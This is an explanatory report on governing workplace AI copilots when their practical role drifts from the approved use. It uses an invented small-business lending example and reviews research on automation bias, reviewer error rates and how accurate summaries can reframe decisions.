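# Governing workplace AI copilots when their role in human judgement drifts from its intended use

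## What a workplace copilot is and what it is approved to do

A workplace copilot is a language-model assistant built into work software, such as a word processor, a mail program or a case-management system. It summarises documents, answers questions about them and drafts text, and a person is responsible for reviewing its output. The company that develops a copilot or puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it in its own work is a deployer. Deployers commonly approve a copilot for a few limited tasks and leave decisions to their staff. This approval covers a particular role, which can change even when the software does not. For example, an assistant that a lender or a police force brought in to summarise files may end up determining which files staff read carefully.

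### From language model to copilot

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns statistical patterns. When a user types a request, the program calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Microsoft's *What can Copilot do?* describes Copilot similarly, and adds that developers use human demonstrations to steer the model towards the behaviour they want. The same procedure can produce correct and incorrect statements about a company's debts in equally fluent prose, so somebody has to check them.

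A language model on its own has no information about a particular loan applicant, so the other parts of a copilot supply it. Furmakiewicz, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of AI copilots*, describe how they built copilots for retailers at Microsoft. Developers write a system prompt, a page or more of standing instructions that set the copilot's task, limits, tone and output format. Plugins fetch documents or database records, and some carry out actions such as sending an email. Software called the orchestrator passes material between the user's screen, the model and the plugins, while filters check for harmful content. When a shopper asks for a red dress, the model returns the name of a search function with the values "red" and "dress", and the orchestrator runs the search and calls the model again to turn the results into a reply. The reply therefore depends on the instructions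 and the search as well as on the model. Furmakiewicz and colleagues warn that small changes to the wording of a system prompt can alter a copilot's behaviour considerably.

The sequence is similar in an office program. According to Microsoft's training material on Microsoft 365 Copilot, it starts when a user types a request in, say, Word. The software adds relevant text from files the user already has permission to open and sends both to the language model. It then runs security and compliance checks on the response and returns it to Word. The user can review the response there, but none of the steps Microsoft lists ensures that the user does.

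### A copilot in a lending office

One example is a copilot used by a small-business lender. A joinery firm asks for $200,000 to buy a cutting machine, and its file holds an application form, three years of tax returns, bank statements, accounts and some letters. The copilot summarises the file in two pages and flags concerns, such as a missing document or a figure that differs between two documents. It then drafts the credit memo, which records the case for and against the loan and the reasons for the lender's decision. An underwriter, the employee who judges whether the lender should take the risk, reviews and edits the draft, then makes the decision. The lender has approved the copilot to summarise and draft but not to recommend, and the memo template leaves the recommendation for the underwriter to write.

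The example is invented, but banks are doing every part of it. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype at Erste Bank that extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan applications against them for exceptions and missing information. An executive of the Georgian lender TBC Bank told S&P Global (2025) that AI produces 60% to 70% of the "credit paper process" in corporate banking, including company analysis and financial assessments. That figure is the bank's own estimate, and it measures how much of the paperwork AI produces, not how much the paperwork influences the decision. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) observes from legal practice, without giving figures, that such tools often enter the credit process without anyone adding them to the credit policy or the lender's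 model inventory.

Summarising is also harder to separate from recommending than an approval may imply. In Microsoft's *Using Copilot to modernize lending processes*, a scenario for prospective customers, the software first compiles the borrower's documents into a report. In the next step it helps to "assess the loan application", with financial ratios, peer comparisons and a review of the internal credit rating. A deployer that has approved only the report could find that users can easily go on to the assessment. Flagging concerns can also steer a decision without giving a verdict, since a memo with six concerns and one strength leans towards a negative recommendation, whoever writes it.

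### Why a score is easier to see

Lenders have long used statistical models, but their experience with them is a poor guide to copilots. A traditional underwriting model uses facts about the applicant to estimate a number, such as the probability that the borrower will fail to repay. The lender approves the loan if that probability is at or below a set threshold and refuses it otherwise. If the threshold is 5% and the model's estimate for the joinery firm is 6.2%, the firm gets no loan under the rule. If the underwriter lends anyway, the lender can log the override.

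From this, a manager can work out a lot about how the score affects the lender's decisions. She can count how often underwriters depart from the rule, and in which direction. She can raise *t* to 7% on paper and list last year's refusals that would have been approved. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) calls such features points of control, which include validation, monitoring, fair-lending tests and the reasons a lender gives an applicant it turns down.

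The copilot's output is two pages of prose, with no threshold to adjust and no decision for an underwriter to override. The lender can store the draft with the final memo and count the edits, but an unedited draft could mean that the underwriter read the whole file and agreed with every line, or that she never opened the file. Nobody can rerun last year's decisions with different summaries, because no written rule connects the summary to the decision. As Simons and Broniatowski argue, describing a copilot as "advisory" does not settle what it does. In underwriting, it may affect what underwriters notice and how they put their reasons together.

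The contrast is only partial, because a score can influence an underwriter who has discretion, and the override log does not record how much thought she gave to each case where she agreed with the score. But the lender has a score, a rule and a count of departures from that rule, which is more than it has for the copilot.

Simons and Broniatowski also tried to test the difference by simulation. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles in a consumer lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to difficult cases. A language model then marked the 120 answers. All 60 answers about a scoring model got full marks for how well the guidance fitted the system, compared with 33 of the 60 about an underwriting copilot. This is weak evidence about lenders, because no person or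 organisation took part, language models both wrote and marked the answers, and the prompts spelled out what each system was for. The argument from points of control is a better reason to accept the contrast, and it doesn't depend on the simulation.

US bank regulators draw a similar line. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued revised guidance jointly with two other agencies in April. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score fits that definition. The agencies excluded generative AI, which includes copilots, from the guidance because they considered it too new and too fast-changing.

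### What a written approval contains

A copilot's intended use is the set of tasks, users and conditions for which a provider supplies it or an organisation approves it. Legal definitions of intended purpose differ in detail. Some organisations document the intended use carefully. Kent Police (2026), an English force, published a mandatory procedure for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January, with a table of permitted and prohibited uses for officers and staff. The table below compares the procedure's main elements with what the lender in the example might write.

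| Element | Kent Police | The lender (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Meeting transcripts, briefings, research papers, timelines from witness statements, searches for patterns in evidence or intelligence | Summaries of application files, lists of missing or conflicting items, first drafts of credit memos |
| Barred tasks | Creating or rewording witness statements and case-file forms | Recommending approval, refusal or loan terms |
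| Limits on data | No connection to police systems such as Athena; only the web, attached documents and, with a full licence, Microsoft 365 files that the user may already open | The applicant's own file; no health information and no other customer's records |
| Required review | A check for accuracy before anyone uses, shares or stores the output; the user stays responsible | The underwriter checks the draft against the file before signing |
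| Renewal | Full review of the procedure every three months | Review every six months |

Kent Police's main prohibition, which follows guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, is on using Copilot to create or enhance anything that forms part of the evidential chain. The force allows it to be used to analyse evidence for possible lines of enquiry, on the ground that this "does not affect the evidential chain".

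Kent Police's rule distinguishes between types of document, which is useful because any officer can tell a witness statement from a briefing. No sentence from Copilot ends up in a witness statement, but the lines of enquiry it suggests determine where officers look next, and so whose statements they take. Checking Copilot's output for accuracy will catch a misread date, but will do little about a lead that nobody followed because it was missing from the list. This influence on officers' judgement is harder to identify than a type of document, and the rule mostly doesn't address it.

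A new framework also prompts bank examiners in the United States to look for changes in how banks use AI. The OCC announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The part on permitted use covers authorised uses and users, access to data and systems, boundaries, and "scope drift", according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

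### When the role departs from the approval

A copilot's practical role is what it does in the work as people actually carry it out, including how much its output counts in their decisions. At approval, this may closely match the intended use. Suppose that at first the underwriter reads the joinery firm's file, forms a view, and then turns to the draft. Nine months later she opens the draft first and reads the file only if the copilot has flagged something. The copilot now does the screening, although nobody has changed the model, the system prompt or the approval, which still reads "summarise and draft". Role drift is a change of this kind, in which the practical role moves away from the intended use over time.

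People who build these systems know that one model can hold quite different roles. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewees were mostly comfortable with a language model as a "tool", where a person reviews its suggestions and it is clear who is responsible for its errors. They hesitated over a "teammate" that contributes to the reasoning itself, because they found it hard to tell who was then responsible for the outcome. Some teams narrowed the task or added review steps to move a system back towards being a tool. The interviews concern how people position a system when they design it, so they are evidence about intended use and provide little evidence about what happens after launch. Still, the lender's approval clearly describes a tool, and by the ninth month the underwriter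 has something closer to a teammate.

The difference could also affect how closely a supervisor examines the lender's copilot. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples for examiners put AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest of four risk tiers, while the OCC says internal drafting assistance may carry less risk than a far simpler system that can start transactions. The copilot could count as either AI-assisted underwriting or drafting assistance, depending on its role in practice.

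### Three ways a copilot can do harm

The simplest is model error. The joinery firm received a one-off insurance payment of $300,000, and the copilot's summary counts it as sales, so the firm looks healthier than it is. Anyone who compares the summary with the bank statements can find the mistake.

Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or unfit for the decision at hand. Reliance here means acting on the output, whatever the person's attitude to it. An underwriter who lets the insurance mistake through is overrelying, but overreliance can also happen when the output is accurate. Suppose the copilot correctly writes in its summary that the bank statements show no missed payments, but the statements cover only six months. The underwriter takes this to mean the applicant has a clean credit history and does not order a credit report, which would have shown a default two years earlier.

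In reframing, the output is accurate but changes which facts, questions or reasons a person considers. The joinery firm's sales fell last year, and it has since signed a large contract with a housebuilder. The summary contains no false statement for the underwriter to correct, but it opens with the fall in sales and mentions the contract only in its last paragraph. She spends her time considering whether sales will keep falling. If she had read only the file, she might have asked whether the contract covers the repayments, which is arguably the better question.

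Testing the model catches the insurance payment but misses the other two cases. Furmakiewicz and colleagues scored a copilot for shop staff on whether its answers were grounded in the source documents, relevant, clear, complete and acceptable to human judges, using reference answers as an aid. The criteria are sensible, and the completeness one would catch a summary that left out the housebuilder's contract. But all five assess only the text, so the summary with the contract in its last paragraph and the true sentence about missed payments could both meet all five.

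The copilot turns an application file *x* into a draft *y* = *f*(*x*). The lender's decision is *d* = *g*(*x*, *y*, *c*), where *c* stands for working conditions, including the time allowed for each file, the order in which the underwriter reads things, and whether a supervisor ever checks. A model test examines *f*, but overreliance and reframing arise in *g*, which can change while *f* stays the same. The OCC's examiners also have a reason to look at *g*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the framework raises the question of whether the people overseeing higher-consequence uses have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

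Simons and Broniatowski use the term "system-in-use" for the model together with the workflow, users, records, supervision and incentives through which its output takes effect. Where to draw the boundary of this system is a practical problem with several competing answers, but even a simple case is hard to describe without some such concept. Two lenders might buy the same copilot and give it the same instructions, but one might allow an hour for each file and the other ten minutes. A test of the joinery summary would give both lenders the same score despite this difference.

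## How reviewers come to accept a copilot's errors

The lender in the example depends on its underwriter to catch a wrong summary before it affects a loan. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, tends to undermine this kind of check. Researchers first described the problem in aviation, long before workplace copilots existed, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea from there to medical software. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes a passage in which Skitka and colleagues argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have.

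People can also make the opposite mistake. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse" (cited in Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Lee and See (2004) set the goal of appropriate reliance in *Trust in Automation*, which means relying on a system as far as its abilities justify. People may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and not only because they trust it (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025). An underwriter who distrusts the copilot may still sign its draft because the memo is due.

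Appropriate reliance on a single draft means accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. But the underwriter doesn't know which it is until she has checked, and checking takes time.

### The steps of a review

When a draft arrives, the reviewer decides how much of it to check, checks that much against a source, and then accepts, edits or rejects it.

A muddled paragraph in a junior analyst's memo often shows that he didn't understand the accounts, so his supervisor knows where to look. A copilot's draft can be fluent even where it is wrong, so she loses that clue. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this fluency for reliability. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, although looking up a case is one of the easiest checks a lawyer can make. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that fluent text worsens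 automation bias as plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

The underwriter then decides how much to check, and rare errors and time pressure both push her towards checking less. Suppose she believes one draft in fifty contains a serious mistake and a full check against the file takes forty minutes. Even if she caught every mistake, she would spend more than 33 hours checking for each one she found. Her manager can see how many files she finishes in a week, but not the mistakes she would have caught with more time.

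Thorough checking also uses up much of the time that a copilot saves. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients, reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each note. At that rate, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. A lender that buys a copilot to save time and then cuts the time allowed for each file largely determines how thoroughly its staff can check the copilot's work.

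When the underwriter does check, her chance of finding an error depends partly on what she checks against. A wrong figure is easy to find if the bank statement is open on the next screen. An omission is harder to find, because she has to think of something that isn't on the page. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry from interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks. Such teams usually struggle with too many false alarms. As they delegated more to language models, the interviewees worried more about real attacks that a model would miss and nobody would then examine. These are the judgements of people who know the work, not counts of missed attacks.

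Users defer more to an output when it is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and generative AI. A reviewer can also check an output against a source that isn't independent. If an underwriter checks a credit memo against the copilot's own summary, an insurance payment that the copilot misclassified as sales will appear as sales in both. Asking the copilot for its reasons may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models on second opinions from medical teams, cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues that biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

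At the last step, shared responsibility makes an error easier to accept. The underwriter knows that a credit committee will read the memo, and the committee knows that the underwriter has checked it. As an illustration with invented numbers, if two reviewers each independently miss 30% of wrong drafts, only 9% get past both. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 60%, 36% get past both, more than the 30% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since they read the same text and are likely to miss the same things. Experiments on AI-drafted text have mostly tested reviewers one at a time, so this argument rests on how such work is organised.

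### How a more accurate copilot can leave more errors

A short formula connects the copilot's accuracy with the reviewer's:

final error rate = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

Here *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *r* is the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong draft, and *u* is the chance that she spoils a correct one, for example by changing a true sales figure to a false one. The formula assumes that she or somebody else corrects every wrong draft she rejects. If a share *s* of those corrections fail, the final error rate is higher by *q* × (1 − *r*) × *s*.

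Suppose the underwriter never introduces an error into a correct draft, so *u* is zero, and the lender replaces its copilot with a better one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts in review.

| | Old copilot | New copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts (*q*) | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Share of wrong drafts accepted (*r*) | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong final memos | 30 (3.0%) | 35 (3.5%) |

The new copilot makes half as many mistakes, but more mistakes end up in the lender's memos. The break-even point is an *r* of 60%, because 60% of 50 drafts is 30. Testing the two copilots without reviewers would show only the drop in mistakes.

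The increase from 30% to 70% is a large assumption, but some increase is likely even if the underwriter stays just as careful. Suppose that 50 of the old copilot's 100 wrong drafts had obvious mistakes, of which she missed 10%, and the other 50 had subtle mistakes, of which she missed half. She accepted 5 drafts with obvious mistakes and 25 with subtle ones, which gives the original 30%. If the new copilot makes only the subtle mistakes, *r* rises to 50% without any change in her behaviour. Final errors fall from 3.0% to 2.5%, when the lender might have expected them to halve. Any drop in her care would add to these errors, and if she starts missing more than 60% of the subtle mistakes, the lender is worse off than before.

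### Experiments with wrong output

In the experiment closest to the underwriter's job, Biro and colleagues (2025; reported in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*) asked 20 practising primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors: misspelling a drug name, giving outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, failing to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and mistaking a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one caught and corrected all four errors.

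In the formula, *q* was 22% and *r* was at least 65%, so at least 14% of the replies would have gone out with one of these errors. According to the report, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts with no edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. They presumably improved the wording or the tone, and anyone who counted edits as a sign of review would have thought they were attentive.

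After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggested that seeing so many sound drafts may have made the doctors less attentive, which would fit the worked example. The study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group that saw more or fewer errors. It was also a small simulation in which no real patients were waiting for answers.

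Doctors in real clinics seem choosier about which drafts they use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including pilots in working clinics. Clinicians in those pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. A draft can't mislead a doctor who ignores it, so the simulation may overstate how many errors reach patients. It may still be a fair guide to what happens when doctors do use a draft.

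*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The suggestions were ratings on a standard scale, so the experiment is good evidence that people follow a wrong rating from a system they trust, but weaker evidence that they accept errors in prose, such as a summary.

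A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

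Only half the recommendations were flawed, so if the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the loss on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. The trial shows less about training than its title implies because it had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a lot or not at all. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the gap could partly reflect good advice helping one group as well as bad advice harming the other.

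In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below its baseline. So at least some of the harm comes from bad advice replacing judgements that people would otherwise have got right.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is harder to interpret. When a model gave physicians a biased answer, their second attempt at a diagnosis was often no better than the first, or worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't make this less common. But a physician who sensibly ignored the biased answer would also have kept her first diagnosis, so an unchanged diagnosis doesn't show that she was misled. The main odds ratio is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 6 to almost 5,900. The physicians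 tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so some of them apparently noticed a problem.

Reviewers do much better in some settings. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *For the record* reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, and the reviewers added no errors of their own, then *r* was about 12%. Speech-recognition errors are common and many read as nonsense, which makes them easier to catch than a plausible sentence in a draft that is usually right. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the difference in *r*. They do show that *r* can range from about 12% to 75% depending on the task, so a lender can't assume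 a value for its own underwriters.

### When more deference reduces errors

There is a serious argument that in many cases the reviewer should defer more. If she accepts every draft as it stands, then *r* is 100%, *u* is zero, and the final error rate is *q*. Her review lowers that rate only if she corrects more drafts than she spoils.

When a copilot is accurate, a reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. An underwriter who catches 60% of the wrong drafts corrects 30 and lets 20 through. If she also spoils 4% of the 950 correct drafts, she adds 38 errors, for a total of 58. Signing everything unread would have left 50. Let *r* be the share of wrong drafts she accepts and *u* the share of correct drafts she spoils. At this level of accuracy, cutting *u* by one percentage point prevents 9.5 errors, while raising *r* by one point adds only half an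 error. Total errors therefore fall as long as *r* rises by less than 19 points for each point she takes off *u*.

Experiments support this argument. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, reports that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the loss was greater in tasks that involved making decisions. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, collaboration improved results when people outperformed the model and made them worse when the model outperformed people.

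A well-known medical trial supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians with GPT-4 may have gained so little because they wrote their own prompts and received worse answers than the researchers did, but some of them presumably also overruled good answers. According to epocrates, reluctance to follow algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. For this reason, some researchers now question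 the assumption that a physician's involvement always makes AI safer. In an article that Medical Economics covered in August, they argue that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding the physician back tends to make outcomes worse.

In another trial, physicians gained most of the benefit of the AI's advice. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a study of 70 US physicians, who averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82% when they formed their own view before seeing it. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either assisted group. The physicians therefore added nothing measurable to the AI's score, as we would expect if the argument for deference is right.

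The broadest recent test in medicine gives the argument partial support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested a model alone, clinicians working with the model did not always do better than the model alone. This does not show that the model alone usually does better, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They found no overall difference in time across three studies. *AI Consilium*, which also draws on a second meta-analysis from this year, similarly reports that clinicians with a model outperform clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, but that the size of the effect varies a lot and publication bias may inflate it. A newer study's title names both the benefit and the risk: *Large language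 models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

The results on paperwork matter more for the lender, because its copilot writes documents. Wang and colleagues found that documentation quality improved but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. If 30% of the lender's drafts were wrong, cutting *u* by one point would prevent 7 errors in 1,000 and raising *r* by one point would add 3, so *r* could rise by only 2.3 points for each point cut from *u* before total errors increased, compared with 19 in the trade-off above. The case for deference is therefore fairly strong for diagnosing written cases and much weaker for drafting documents from a file.

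Some of this evidence also comes from older models. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Qazi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and today's models are considerably more capable. A better model should lower *q*, which strengthens the case for deference, but researchers would have to measure *r* again. Some are already doing so with later models, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1.

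### What accuracy alone leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. In the patient-message experiment, a misspelt drug name and a missed case of ketoacidosis each counted as one faulty draft, though the second could kill a child within days. A lender could weight errors by their cost, because a copilot that makes fewer errors than an underwriter might still make more of the costly ones. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that future trials put safety and error measures first.

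A trial measures a copilot's accuracy only on the information the trial supplies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. In such studies, the model and the physician have the same information. The underwriter, however, may have visited the joinery firm's workshop and seen that the old cutting machine stands idle half the week, which the file doesn't mention. Even if the copilot is better than her at reading files, she could be right to overrule it, because deferring to its average accuracy would mean ignoring a fact that only she has.

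Errors that come from one source also tend to repeat. An underwriter who confuses insurance payments with sales does so in her own files, and a colleague may correct her. A copilot with the same weakness can repeat the mistake in the files of every underwriter who uses it. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this concern about critical sectors, where many organisations may buy the same system and so share its faults. Two lenders with equal error rates could face quite different losses if one lender's errors are scattered and the other's all concern the same type of borrower.

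More basically, the lender may not know *q* at all. Researchers write their cases with an answer key, but the lender learns whether a loan was good only after months or years, and it never learns what would have happened to the applicants it refused. A credit memo can also be partly right. If nine statements are correct and the tenth leaves out the housebuilder's contract, the lender has to decide whether the draft counts as wrong before it can calculate anything. It can score well-defined items, such as whether the sales figure matches the accounts, and perhaps establish that the copilot reads bank statements more accurately than its underwriters do. It would struggle much more to show that the copilot is better at judging which risks matter.

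Where a lender does have such evidence, more deference may well be the right policy. It could approve the copilot to extract figures without a line-by-line check, test it for that role, and tell underwriters to spend the time they save on the contract and the workshop. An underwriter who drifts into skipping the check without that approval may produce equally accurate figures for a while. But her lender still believes that she checks them, so it has no reason to watch for the copilot starting to get them wrong.

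## How a copilot shapes judgement even when it is accurate

If the lender's copilot never made a mistake, *q* in the formula for final errors would be zero. The copilot could still change the underwriter's decisions through reframing, because a two-page summary has to leave out most of the file and put the rest in some order.

A copilot's draft can reframe a case in four ways. The selection of facts determines which ones reach the underwriter. Their order and emphasis affect how much weight she gives to each. Wording matters most where the file is ambiguous, because the draft has to describe the ambiguity somehow. The draft can also supply a ready-made reason for a decision she has not yet thought through.

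### One file, two accurate summaries

Suppose the joinery firm's file contains six facts that bear on the $200,000 loan. Sales fell 12% last year, from $2 million to $1.76 million. The fire that led to the insurance payment closed the workshop for seven weeks of that year. In November the firm paid two suppliers late, and nothing in the file explains why. Last year's cash flow would have covered a year's repayments on the new loan 1.2 times. The firm has since signed a $900,000 contract with a housebuilder, and the housebuilder can cancel it on 60 days' notice.

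A cautious summary might read:

> Sales fell 12% last year, to $1.76 million. In November the firm paid two suppliers late, which may point to a cash shortage. Last year's cash flow would have covered the new repayments only 1.2 times. The firm has signed a $900,000 contract with a housebuilder, which can cancel on 60 days' notice.

A favourable summary might read:

> The firm has signed a $900,000 contract with a housebuilder. Sales fell 12% to $1.76 million last year, when a fire closed the workshop for seven weeks. Cash flow would still have covered the new repayments 1.2 times. In November the firm paid two suppliers late, which may reflect disruption from the fire.

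The two summaries open with different facts, and each leaves something out. The cautious one omits the fire, and the favourable one omits the housebuilder's right to cancel. One describes the same figure as "only" 1.2 and the other as "still" 1.2, and each gives a different, properly hedged explanation for the late payments. The cautious draft memo ends with "The main risk is that repayment depends on a contract the customer can cancel." The favourable one ends with "The main strength is that the firm could have met the repayments even in a disrupted year." Neither sentence is a recommendation, so both stay within what the lender approved.

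An underwriter who reads the cautious summary sees a shrinking firm that is counting on one customer. She asks what happens if the housebuilder cancels, finds no good answer, and declines. If she reads the favourable summary, she sees a firm that got through a bad year and has work ahead of it. Because she knows about the fire, she can also work out that sales averaged about $39,100 for each week the workshop was open, up from $38,500 a week the year before, and she approves. Someone who had read the whole file could defend either decision, so the lender can't mark either as wrong.

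An accuracy test checks each statement in a summary against the file. Both summaries get full marks because every statement in them is true. The lender could add a completeness test that counts how many of the six facts each summary contains, but both would score five. In the earlier notation, the drafts *y*₁ and *y*₂ are equally accurate about the same file *x*, yet *g*(*x*, *y*₁, *c*) is a refusal and *g*(*x*, *y*₂, *c*) is a loan.

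Automated checks are especially poor at finding what a draft leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines language models that check AI-written clinical notes for faithfulness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a checker scored 0.89 on content present in the notes. On omissions, changes to the checker's scope, output format and number of attempts raised the score only from 0.500 to 0.634. One checker already in use was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors", which is understandable, since every summary omits something. Deleting that line didn't help, and telling the checker to report omissions brought its score only to 0.556.

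### Which facts survive

Company filings provide some of the best recent evidence on selection. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used language models to summarise documents from large US companies: 300 sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss the results, and 297 earnings calls. Two other language models read the originals and the summaries and judged whether each supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. When the summarising models were given a plain instruction to pick out the most important facts, their summaries were about 4% of the original length. For the quarterly reports, the verdict changed in 31.5% of cases when the judging models read these summaries instead of the originals, and in 7.0% when they reread the originals, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

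Lee and colleagues then compared the facts in the originals with those in the summaries. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting details made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% in the summaries. The fire at the joinery firm is one such fact, because it affects how a reader should interpret the fall in sales. Adding the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37% of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

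Lost caveats only partly explain the changed verdicts. The summaries of earnings calls kept most of the context, yet the verdict still changed in 24.9% of cases, compared with 5.7% on rereading. Telling the model to preserve caveats and comparisons reduced the rate of changed verdicts for quarterly reports to 21.2%, which was still three times the rate on rereading.

A lender can't use these figures to estimate how often its underwriters would change their minds. The decision-makers were language models, which couldn't call the company or check the source when a summary lacked detail. Lee and colleagues describe the summaries as factually plausible, so errors may explain some of the changed decisions. The comparison with the full document also assumes a reader who absorbs all of it, while a tired underwriter might miss the fire on page 31 even without a copilot. But the experiment shows that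 a summary can keep the headline figures and still omit information that a decision depended on.

### Order, emphasis and wording

People can make different choices when logically equivalent options are presented differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and *Framing Matters* (2026) traces the research back to Tversky and Kahneman's work around 1980. A copilot can produce this effect without anyone intending it, because it rewords whatever it summarises.

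In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries by language models change a text's tone. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed in 21.86% of cases, though complete reversals were rare. Among these, review summaries mostly turned positive text neutral, while interview summaries shifted between neutral and negative in both directions. According to Lee and colleagues, Alessa and colleagues also found that generated text shifted people's purchase decisions.

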